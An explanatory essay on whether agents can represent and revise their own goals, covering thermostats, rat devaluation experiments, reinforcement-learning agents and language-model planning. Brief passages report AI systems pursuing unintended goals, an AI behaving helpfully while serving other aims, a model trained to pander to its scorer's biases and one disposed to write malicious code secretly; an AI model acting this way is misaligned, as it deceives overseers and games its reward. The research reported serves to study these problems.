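# Whether goal-directed agents can represent and revise their own goals

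## Having a goal and thinking about a goal

A goal-directed agent is, roughly, one whose behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. People and many animals fit this description, and some biologists extend it to single cells, as engineers do to machines. Some of these agents can also think about the goals they pursue. A person can ask whether a career is worth having, decide that it is not, and aim at something else. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability an agent needs in order to have goals at all, and about how much of it an animal or a computer program could have. Philosophers, psychologists, decision theorists and AI researchers have each worked on parts of the problem, and they use "goal" in different ways. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join that field, treats finding a precise definition of an AI system's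 goals as an open problem.

### A thermostat, a rat, a chess program and a runner

*The Road to Wanting*, an online essay accompanying the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the simplest house thermostat as two thin strips of different metals, welded together, that bend as the temperature changes. At 70°F, the bent metal trips a switch for the heater, and at 74°F it turns on the air conditioning. The switches steer the temperature of the house, but nothing in the device represents a temperature or the range in which the house is supposed to stay. The engineer who designed the thermostat had that range in mind, but the engineer's thought is not part of the device. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, because the device makes no prediction that the result could contradict.

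A digital thermostat is a slightly harder case because it stores the target temperature as a number, which one could call a representation of the goal. But the device can only compare that number with the current reading and switch the heating on or off. It cannot weigh the target against the heating bill or work out what the target is for.

Some theorists would say that even a thermostat's metal strip has a goal. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a framework for comparing very different kinds of minds, argues that full-blown goals must have evolved from minimal versions, and that a simple self-correcting circuit is the obvious candidate for such a version. *Mind Everywhere* applies the same framework and treats intelligence as a matter of degree. The lowest forms need only persistence and some flexibility about means, while the highest include metacognition, or thinking about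 one's own thinking. Granting the thermostat a goal in this minimal sense leaves open whether an agent can examine its goals.

A rat may press a lever for food because past rewards have tied pressing to the sight of the lever, in which case it would go on pressing even if it no longer wanted the food. Or it may press because it expects pressing to produce food and wants food now. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) reports that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson counts only the second kind of behaviour as goal-directed, and that he argues rats are capable of it. If Dickinson is right, something in the rat represents the food. But the rat may not represent its own wanting of the food, because an inner state can represent an outcome and drive an animal towards it without the animal representing that outcome as its goal.

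The chess program comes from an anecdote of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer complained of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", and the remark predicted the program's play well, although no line in it had that content. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out several ways in which such a program might be built, all of which look the same from across the board:

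- While it runs, the program constructs and stores the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece, which early in the game happens to be the queen.
- The program contains an instruction to bring the queen out early and executes it, without ever storing anything about queens as a goal.
- The program considers low-rated pieces first and moves on when no move scores well enough. The scoring favours aggression, few opening moves are aggressive, and so the search reaches the queen too soon.
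- The program plays a poor set of tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them to draw the queen out. Here, as Cummins remarks, early deployment is really the opponent's goal.

Only the program that stores the goal represents anything about deploying the queen. Cummins compares the program that merely executes an instruction to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. The instruction is stored in a file on the computer's disk, but the interpreter that runs the program reads that file, and the chess system itself has no access to it.

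*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses the example of a person training for the Boston marathon to show what a goal does in a mind. The goal steers the runner towards a training plan, sensible meals and the starting line on the right day. It also combines with her other goals and beliefs. If she also wants to avoid injury, she continues her practice runs but lengthens them more gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she adds it to her routine. She can also notice that the marathon is her goal, wonder whether it deserves her Sunday mornings, and drop it. Abel and Ho's account does not require this last ability.

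### Terms

The *operative goal* is the outcome or standard that actually steers an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent represents it. All four examples have one, if we allow a minimal sense of the term for the thermostat. Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, similarly uses "goal" for an outcome to which an action is directed. If someone swings a child around to make her laugh and breaks a vase, the goal was the laughter, not the breakage. Operative goals can be hard to identify from outside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI system with other aims may still behave helpfully because doing so serves those aims.

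A *represented goal* is one that the agent stores in a form its own reasoning can use, combine or compare. Many psychologists use the word "goal" only in this sense. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, uses "goal" for an objective in the mind that regulates conduct, and "function" for an effect that merely reinforces or selects a behaviour. Engineers can build represented goals into an agent explicitly. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact code for the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. The agent's choice of action depends on the code, so changing the code changes which goal the agent pursues.

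Abel and Ho give an example of why it matters how a goal is stored. A rat has one good route to a big cheese that passes a small blue one, and another that passes a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route for the combined goal.

A *self-attributed goal* is one that the agent believes it has. The belief can be wrong, so this goal can differ from the operative goal. Castelfranchi describes people who act on a learned expectation of relief even though, on reflection, they would prefer to act differently. Afterwards, they explain their choice with reasons that may not be the real ones.

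A *final goal* is pursued for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is pursued because it serves another goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the same distinction but uses "terminal" instead of "final". A goal can be both, as when someone runs because she loves it and also to lower her blood pressure.

Three more terms from decision theory and AI get confused with goals. A *utility function* gives each possible outcome or history a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. The particular numbers mean little because, in the standard theory, if *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. A theorist can therefore use a utility function to describe an agent that has no such numbers inside it.

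A *reward function* scores an agent's experience or behaviour, either to train the agent or to define its task. In training, it is usually part of the training setup, and the agent may end up pursuing something else. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from such scores, hold that every goal amounts to maximising some reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this "reward hypothesis" as one of the three dogmas. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a reward. The paper cites a theorem that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, one can divide the possible ways of behaving into acceptable and unacceptable so that no reward function that depends only on the latest state captures the division.

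A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what has happened so far. A policy, such as the thermostat's two switches, can serve a goal without containing it. For the runner, the utility function would rank a slow finish against a fast one with a torn tendon, the reward function might be a coach's points for each session, and the policy determines what she does when the alarm rings.

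*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that researchers should study goal-directed behaviour as something that emerges from interaction with an environment. This is plausible for operative goals, and the chess program whose opponents draw out its queen strongly supports it. The view is less helpful for explaining revision, because an agent that reasons its way out of a goal must somehow have that goal available to its reasoning. A defender can answer that "reasoning about a goal" is also just a description that observers find useful. But that description would still have to fit the runner and not the thermostat, and the defender would need to explain the difference between them.

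### Four things people call revising a goal

Suppose the runner stops doing her long Sunday runs in March. Okasha observes that when an action fails, people sometimes try another means to the same goal, and sometimes change the goal or give up. The runner may have done either, or she may have changed in one of two other ways that are easy to mistake for these.

She may have *swapped an instrumental goal*. Her knee hurts on tarmac, so she does her long sessions in a swimming pool, but she still aims to run the marathon. She can judge the swap by whether it serves that final goal. Abel and Ho discuss a runner who adopts the intermediate goal of beating yesterday's time. If improvement counts in her favour and backsliding does not count against her, she can best satisfy that goal by slowing down and speeding up again for ever, which won't get her to the Boston marathon. She can see the fault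 because she still has the marathon to compare the intermediate goal with.

She may have *made a vague goal precise*. She began by wanting to "do well" at Boston, and has now decided that this means finishing in under four hours and without injury, which rules out her old Sunday distances. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that it can be hard to tell whether one is making enough progress towards a qualitative goal, which is a practical reason to make such goals more precise. Her original goal limits how she can do this, since coming last on purpose would not count as doing well, but it leaves her to choose between a fast time and an enjoyable race. In making that choice, she adds something to the goal.

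Or she may have *corrected a false belief about her goal*. She always said that she ran for her health. Then she notices that she never misses a session with the running club, skips the dull exercises that would protect her joints, and loses interest on any Sunday when nobody is there to see her. She concludes that she has been running for admiration all along. Her self-attributed goal has changed, but her operative goal has not, at least not yet. She may well act on this conclusion, but it is true or false depending on the facts, like any other belief.

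Finally, she may have *replaced a final goal*. She used to want to run Boston for its own sake. After thinking about it, she no longer considers it worth doing for its own sake, and she now values playing the cello in that way instead. This counts as goal revision only if it results from her reasoning. If a long illness had left her indifferent to running, her goal would have changed without her revising it.

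Philosophers and decision theorists widely regard only the replacement of a final goal as problematic, because it is unclear what standard an agent could use to justify it. If a runner gives up the marathon for the cello, the change is a loss by the standard of her old goal, which is why many theorists expect a rational agent to protect its final goals from change. The change is an improvement by the standard of her new goal, but she did not have that goal until she made the change. If she appeals to something deeper, such as leading a satisfying life, then that seems to have been her final goal all along, with running as a means to it, and she seems only to have swapped one instrumental goal for another.

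A sceptic can extend this last argument to claim that nobody ever revises a final goal by reasoning, because behind each apparent case is a deeper goal that did not change. But the deeper goal tends to become very vague. "A satisfying life" does not favour the cello over the marathon until the runner has decided what would satisfy her, and in deciding that she is doing much of what the sceptic says is impossible. Whether she is making a vague goal precise or choosing a new end is partly a matter of wording. The substantive disagreement is over whether reasons can guide her choice when her existing goals do not settle it.

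### What revision requires

To revise its own final goal by reasoning, an agent must complete several steps in order, and it can fail at any of them.

The agent has to store the goal in a usable form. Cummins's test for knowledge and belief applies fairly well to goals: the content has to exist in the system, serve as a premise in its reasoning, and be open to assessment. A chess program that only executes its instructions fails this test even if it plays well.

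The agent also has to recognise the goal as its own. The runner can represent goals that are not hers, such as her sister's plan to climb Mont Blanc, and a chess program can model its opponent's plan in detail. An agent that misidentifies its own goal may revise the wrong one. A runner who believes she trains for her health, but actually trains for admiration, may argue herself out of caring about her health and go on training just as before.

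To decide whether to revise a goal, an agent has to judge it by some standard, and it is unclear where the standard for a final goal could come from. Proposals include second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, and reasons that do not depend on the agent's desires.

The judgement has to change the goal. People can conclude that an ambition is worthless and keep it anyway.

The new goal also has to take effect. The runner who has sincerely given up Boston may still lace her shoes at five in the morning, because training has become a habit she follows without deciding to. An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by starting to act on a goal it is only considering. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes a safeguard against this for AI systems whose goals people set. People explore alternative goals in separate branches and compare the predicted consequences,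 while the system keeps working towards the goal they have already authorised until they formally adopt another.

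## How goals guide behaviour without being thought about

### Feedback and set points

A machine can pursue a goal by correcting its own errors. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) is the classic account of how this works. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

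The central idea is negative feedback. Let *r*, which engineers call the set point, be the value that a system steers towards, and let *y*(*t*) be its actual value at time *t*. The error is *e*(*t*) = *r* − *y*(*t*), and the system acts to reduce it. For a thermostat, *r* is a temperature, and for a homing torpedo it is an angle of zero between the torpedo's heading and the target ship. A clock does not count as purposeful on this account because its hands do not move towards any final position, even though someone designed it for a purpose.

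Feedback can also go wrong. A device that corrects too strongly overshoots, receives a larger error on the other side, overshoots further, and eventually misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. These patients know what they want to do with the glass, while the torpedo hits its ship without any such knowledge. Having a goal in mind is therefore neither necessary for steering towards it nor enough to ensure that the steering works.

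Some feedback systems also make predictions. A cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes more prediction, because the thrower has to foresee both the target's path and the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that people may differ from other mammals in how many levels of prediction they can manage. These predictions are all about the outside world, so a missile that extrapolates its target's course has a model of the target but none of its own aim.

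The 1943 method was designed to examine only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what is inside the system. It therefore cannot distinguish a device that stores *r* as a number from one, like the thermostat's bent strip, in which the shape of the metal determines *r*. In both devices, every correction is made relative to the set point, so no amount of this feedback will change the set point itself. An engineer can add a second loop that adjusts the first loop's set point, but the second loop then has its own built-in standard.

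### Reasons that nothing in the creature represents

When a paramecium, a single-celled organism, bumps into an obstacle, it reverses the beat of its cilia, backs away and swims off in another direction. A simple reflex that links contact to reversal would produce these movements. Johnson-Laird remarks in *Dennett's Ark* how natural it is to suppose instead that the creature represents the world, works out that something is blocking it, and decides on a new course.

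The reversal still has a reason, since a paramecium that kept pushing at the obstacle would get nowhere. Daniel Dennett calls reasons like this "free-floating rationales". In a standard example, a ground-nesting bird draws a predator away from its chicks by fluttering along as if its wing were broken. Neither the bird nor its ancestors needed to understand why this works. On Dennett's view, natural selection tracked the reason, because birds that behaved this way left more offspring. He thinks such reasons are no more mysterious than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before any physicist calculated one.

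A blog post, *Dan Dennett, “Everybody talks that way”* (2015), objects that these rationales are redundant, because the pattern of behaviour is already there and adding a rationale makes nothing more predictable. The objection is right that the rationale is not an extra cause inside the bird. It is less convincing about explanation, since a biologist who knows what the display is for can work out where to look for it and when it should disappear, for instance once the chicks can fly. If predators stopped falling for the trick, selection might slowly remove the display, but no bird could decide to stop by reasoning from the rationale, because no bird has it as a premise.

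### Testing whether a rat wants what it works for

Experimenters can test whether a rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed in Dickinson's sense. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson set out two criteria. The animal must act because it has learned that the action causes the outcome (the *belief criterion*) and because it currently wants that outcome (the *desire criterion*). Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, describe this combination as practical inference.

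The usual test is called outcome devaluation. Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the first version with illness in 1981, and it has three steps.

1. *Train.* Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. *Devalue.* The experimenters let the rats eat the pellets and then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several rounds of this the rats eat fewer pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and the same injections at separate times, so it has no reason to blame the pellets.
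3. *Test without reward.* The rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive.

The test has to withhold the pellets. If they arrived, a rat might stop pressing just because pressing now had a nasty result. Without them, the rat has never experienced a press followed by a pellet it dislikes, so it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls, which a mere response to the sight of the lever would not explain.

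This is evidence for the desire criterion. The belief criterion also requires that the drop depend on the link between this action and this outcome, not on a general dislike of the place where the animal used to eat. Experimenters can check this by teaching a rat two actions with different rewards and devaluing only one reward.

Experimenters can devalue food by letting animals eat their fill of it, as well as by pairing it with illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice got 45 minutes of free access either to the flavour of liquid food they had been earning or to a different flavour. Mice with limited training then pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they had been earning.

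### When actions become habits

Adams later found that the effect depends on how long the animal has trained. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, which summarises the finding and its replications, moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while overtrained rats press as before. The standard explanation is that the action has become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a goal-directed action as one the animal performs with the goal represented in memory, and a habit as one it performs without that representation.

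Within minutes, a single animal can adjust one behaviour to an outcome's current value and fail to adjust another. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing a lever for food after experimenters had made the food aversive. The same rats made fewer visits to the tray where the food would arrive. So they had information about the food's new value, but it controlled their visits to the tray and not their lever pressing.

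Later results cast doubt on the simple account in which practice turns actions into habits. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* compared 32 rats in three groups after two, eight or 16 sessions. Only the rats with 16 sessions pressed less for the devalued food, and sensitivity was lower again after extended training. If this is right, insensitivity does not always mean that a goal-directed action has become a habit, because here insensitivity came before sensitivity. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats worked for alcohol, and devaluation still strongly reduced their average pressing after at least 100 sessions. But individual rats differed widely, and with more training some became less sensitive to devaluation while others became more sensitive.

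Different reward schedules may explain part of the disagreement. The alcohol rats worked on a ratio schedule, where more presses earn more rewards. The 32 rats worked on an interval schedule, where a reward becomes available after some time and extra presses earn little. Dickinson and Pérez propose that an animal's belief in the link between action and outcome depends on how closely the rates of the two have risen and fallen together in its experience. The belief would then stay strong on a ratio schedule and weaken on an interval schedule, particularly once a well-trained animal presses at a steady rate. In their theory, the habit and goal-directed systems also add their influence together, so behaviour should reflect a mixture of the two more often than a complete switch from one to the other.

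### How an outcome gets its value

A rat can develop an aversion to a food without working any less to get it. In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose solution in a single session, then made them ill once, to separate two explanations of devaluation. If the illness turns sucrose into a signal for more illness, one pairing should be enough to reduce pressing. On the other explanation, called incentive learning, the pairing creates only a hidden aversion, and the rat has to taste the sucrose again and find it disgusting before its pressing changes. The results favoured incentive learning, because only rats that had tasted the sucrose again after their illness pressed less in the test.

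Dickinson gives an example from his own life. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel ill only when he could see the stalls.

Robert Rescorla reported contrary evidence in 1992 and 1994. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the rewards with illness once. Without tasting that reward again, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it. Balleine and Dickinson noticed that their own rats had to push open a panel to reach the sucrose, whereas Rescorla's did not. Straight after the illness, their rats had pushed the panel less often but pressed the lever as much as before. This suggested that the last action before the reward responds to the new value at once, while earlier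 actions respond only after incentive learning.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and half did the reverse. After training with water, all the rats had one session with sucrose, performing each action about six times a minute. Eight rats received a lithium injection, which made them ill, straight after the session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. In an unrewarded test the next day, the immediate group did the second action less than the delayed group (*F*(1,14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ on the first. In a further experiment, all the rats were made ill and half then tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first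 action but did not affect the second.

These experiments used groups of eight, so they cannot settle the matter alone, but the pattern explains why both laboratories got the results they did. It also means that a rat can have more than one value for sucrose at the same time, so it can set out to get sucrose because of an old value and then hesitate at the last step because of a new one.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found a case where a cue's value changed immediately. They taught well-nourished rats that a spray of painfully salty water into the mouth would follow whenever a small metal stick popped out of the wall with a sound. The rats came to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected them with drugs that produced a severe appetite for salt, a state the rats had never been in. When the stick next appeared, without any salt water, the rats rushed over and gnawed at it. *A Neural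 Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that researchers like to use salt in such experiments because laboratory animals almost never lack sodium, so they cannot have learned how good salt tastes when they do. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a theory in which a cue's motivating power depends on the animal's bodily state each time the animal meets it.

The salt experiment does not refute incentive learning. The spray followed the cue within seconds, so the case is more like the last step of a chain than the first. Gnawing the stick also was not a way of getting salt, because the stick was only a signal for it. The behaviour shows that an animal can revalue an outcome without tasting it, but it does not meet the belief criterion.

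A rat that passes the devaluation test has a represented goal, since it combines what it has stored about sucrose with what it knows about the lever. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley argues that such an animal can have reasons of its own even if it can use them only in certain settings, provided its reasons are coherent and it can make mistakes. The rat that works for a drink it will find disgusting seems to be making a mistake of this kind.

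The inference that explains the rat's behaviour needs no premise about the rat itself, such as "I want sucrose". "Pressing brings sucrose" and "sucrose is bad" are enough to stop it pressing. Incentive learning is also not goal revision, because the value of sucrose changes when the rat tastes it, without the rat deciding that sucrose is no longer worth having. None of this is evidence about whether some animals can provide for needs they do not yet feel, which is a harder test.

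### Why a trained network need not contain its reward

Reinforcement learning produces agents whose goals nobody wrote down. The agent is usually a neural network that takes in an observation, such as the pixels of a game, and outputs an action. A training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, but the network need never receive the reward as input.

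A common version of the adjustment makes this clear. It moves the parameters *θ* in the direction of

E[*R*(*τ*) ∇ log *π*(*τ*)],

where *τ* is one run of the game, *R*(*τ*) is the total reward for that run, and *π*(*τ*) is the probability that the network with its present parameters produces it. The reward appears only as a multiplier. Suppose that some other reward function *R*′ gives the same score as *R* to every run that occurs in training. Then the adjustments are identical, and training cannot favour a network that pursues *R* over one that pursues *R*′. Which of the two emerges depends on the design of the network and on which is easier to learn.

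*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that agents can end up with the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

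The tentative "appears to" is needed because the researchers' formal definition depends only on behaviour. It compares the probability of the agent's actions if it is pursuing some reward function with their probability if it is following an arbitrary rule, and requires the first to be higher while the agent's actual reward is low. This can identify an operative goal, but it does not establish that the network represents the end of the level or anything else. The researchers also had to rule out other operative goals, such as heading for a tall wall, and ran further tests that favoured "move right".

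Their other agents failed in different ways. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape, although its training had not favoured either. Another earned its reward by opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys had been a good instrumental goal in training, and the agent continued to pursue it when the extra keys were useless.

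The agents in CoinRun contain an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. Even within one agent, the two learned different stand-ins for the coin, which makes it hard to identify a single goal for the agent.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a training method meant to prevent the problem. In one task, a mouse was supposed to collect cheese, and the researchers separately scored how often it pursued the unintended goal of collecting a dish. Agents that failed to collect the cheese tended to do well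 at collecting the dish, even though training never included a reward for the dish.

### Goal signals that researchers can edit

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers could predict which it would do with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. So the network had at least two goals that guided its behaviour, and the layout of the maze helped determine which one it followed.

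The network has 128 grids of numbers, or channels, about halfway through, containing 32,768 numbers in all. The researchers found that 11 of these channels were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the contents of those channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze.

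The control was partial. It was hard to steer the mouse to some places, particularly those far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The channels track where the cheese is, but the mouse's tendency to go there seems to lie in how the later layers use the channels, much as the thermostat's tendency to heat the house lies in its wiring. The experimenters could redirect the goal by writing to a channel, but the network had no procedure for working out what should be written there.

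Later work found representations of plans as well as places. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the effects of its moves. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes could predict whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction.

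Together, these predictions look like a plan, and the agent changes it. In some levels it began with an obvious route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the obvious route was blocked. In others it reassigned boxes to different targets. When the researchers made it stand still for its first five moves, the plan improved during the wait.

To test whether the plan affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers edited it. In 200 levels with a short path and a long one, they changed the agent's internal activity to mark the short path as unused and direct the agent down the long one. The agent took the long path 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits to a box's planned route worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time. Edits in random directions succeeded far less often.

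Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a network of this kind does it. Some of its channels stand for future pushes in a particular direction. The connections between them extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. An obstacle introduces negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over. There is also some support from an unusual quarter. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents the Sokoban network and the research question, but not the answers. The teams recovered about three quarters of Bush and colleagues' findings, although they did worse on the experiments that edit the plan. (Chung is an author of both papers.)

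Unlike the cheese network, the Sokoban agent builds candidate routes, drops those that fail and acts on the result. But it revises only the means to its goal. Every plan it considers aims to put boxes on targets, and researchers have found nothing in the network that represents this goal as one option among others.

### Plans and goals inside language models

Language models write text one small piece at a time, so it is not obvious that they contain anything like a plan. Rhyming couplets are a good test, because it helps to choose the last word of the second line early. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" active in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line. The line normally ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line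 ending in "habit". In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) could change the rhyme word by intervening at the end of the previous line, in models with as few as a billion parameters. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

A model can represent a goal without using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied the line break in rhyming couplets across three families of models. In the larger models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at that point. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still drew directly on the last word of the first line. Decoding a goal from one place in a network therefore does not show that the representation there affects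 behaviour.

The same gap appears with more ordinary goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through a grid to a goal square. The researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and could locate the goal to within two squares on average. Of the model's moves that were wrong for the real grid, 58 per cent on average were right for the decoded one, so many of its mistakes seem to come from a faulty map rather than a lack of purpose. But editing the activity in a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, which changed only when all the layers were edited at once.

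That model also sometimes pursued keys it had no use for. In a version of the task with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers guess that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the goal in its instructions was competing with an association left over from training, much as the corner competed with the cheese.

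Other studies find representations of how well a task is going. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts how likely the model is to succeed, and others that respond when its prospects turn out better or worse than expected. They call the second kind "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. An estimate of success is useful for pursuing a goal, but it may not specify what the goal is.

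Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the closest thing yet to a goal that a network can use in its own reasoning. The researchers looked for internal representations that, averaged over many contexts, make a model more likely to say a particular word now or later. These made up a small part of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and drew simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In a model trained to pander to the biases of its scoring system, these representations included the words "reward" and "bias". In one disposed to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". The model can use these representations in its reasoning in a way that it cannot use the cheese channels. However, "trick" could be active because the model aims to deceive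 or because it recognises the code in front of it as deceptive, and a list of active words does not show which. Nor does the list show whether the model takes the aim to be its own. Answering that question depends partly on how far to trust what models report about their goals.

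## Goals stored as items a system can add, change and drop

Researchers had to search the maze network for its goals because nobody had written any into it. A programmer can instead give an agent a list of goals, stored separately from the rest of the program. The agent can then check whether it has reached a goal, compare goals, add new ones and delete old ones.

### Plans to run and states to reach

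In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish a goal's *declarative* aspect, a description of the state sought, from its *procedural* aspect, a set of plans for reaching that state. For a runner, the declarative aspect might be "finish the Boston marathon" and the procedural aspect "run 10 kilometres every Tuesday and 25 every Sunday until April". A runner who had only the training plan could keep following it after the race was cancelled, without noticing that it had become pointless. If she missed a fortnight, she could not work out whether to make up the distance, because the plan doesn't include the purpose of the running.

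Many early languages for programming agents stored only plans. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues point out in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that these languages used names such as "commitments", "intentions" and "goals" for structures that were always built from actions. A program can start, pause and cancel a plan, so even a goal stored as a plan is an item it can handle. But the program has no description of the intended result to check the plan against.

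### A goal base and a belief base

De Boer and colleagues designed a language called GOAL to supply that description. A GOAL agent keeps two sets of sentences in the same simple logic, a *belief base* and a *goal base*. Four conditions hold at all times:

- The beliefs are consistent with one another.
- No goal follows from the beliefs, because the agent would then believe that it had already achieved the goal.
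- Each goal is free of contradiction.
- Whatever follows logically from a goal is also a goal, unless the agent already believes it or it is trivially true.

An agent can still have two goals that conflict, such as being at home and being at the cinema, because it can achieve them one after the other.

Two operations change the goal base directly. *Adopt*(φ) adds φ if φ is not contradictory and the agent does not already believe it, and *drop*(φ) removes every goal that entails φ. De Boer and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent with the joint goal of buying two books, Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* and Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason*. If the agent drops the goal of buying Dennett's book, it also loses the joint goal, because buying both books entails buying Dennett's. It keeps the goal of buying Bratman's book.

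The agent acts through rules that pair a condition with an action. One of the shopping agent's rules is

B(*in_cart*(*book*)) ∧ G(*bought*(*book*)) → do(*pay_cart*),

which means that if the agent believes the book is in its cart and has the goal of having bought it, the agent may pay.

Suppose the programmer adds two more rules. The first makes the agent adopt the goal of having bought a book if the user has asked for it, unless the agent believes that it has already bought the book or that the book is out of print. The second makes the agent drop that goal if it believes the book is out of print. A short run might then go as follows, leaving out goals that follow logically from the main one.

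| Step | Event | What the agent newly believes | Main goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for *The Intentional Stance* | The user wants the book | None |
| 2 | The agent adopts a goal | Nothing new | To have bought the book |
| 3 | The agent searches the shop's website | The book is out of print | To have bought the book |
| 4 | The agent drops the goal | Nothing new | None |

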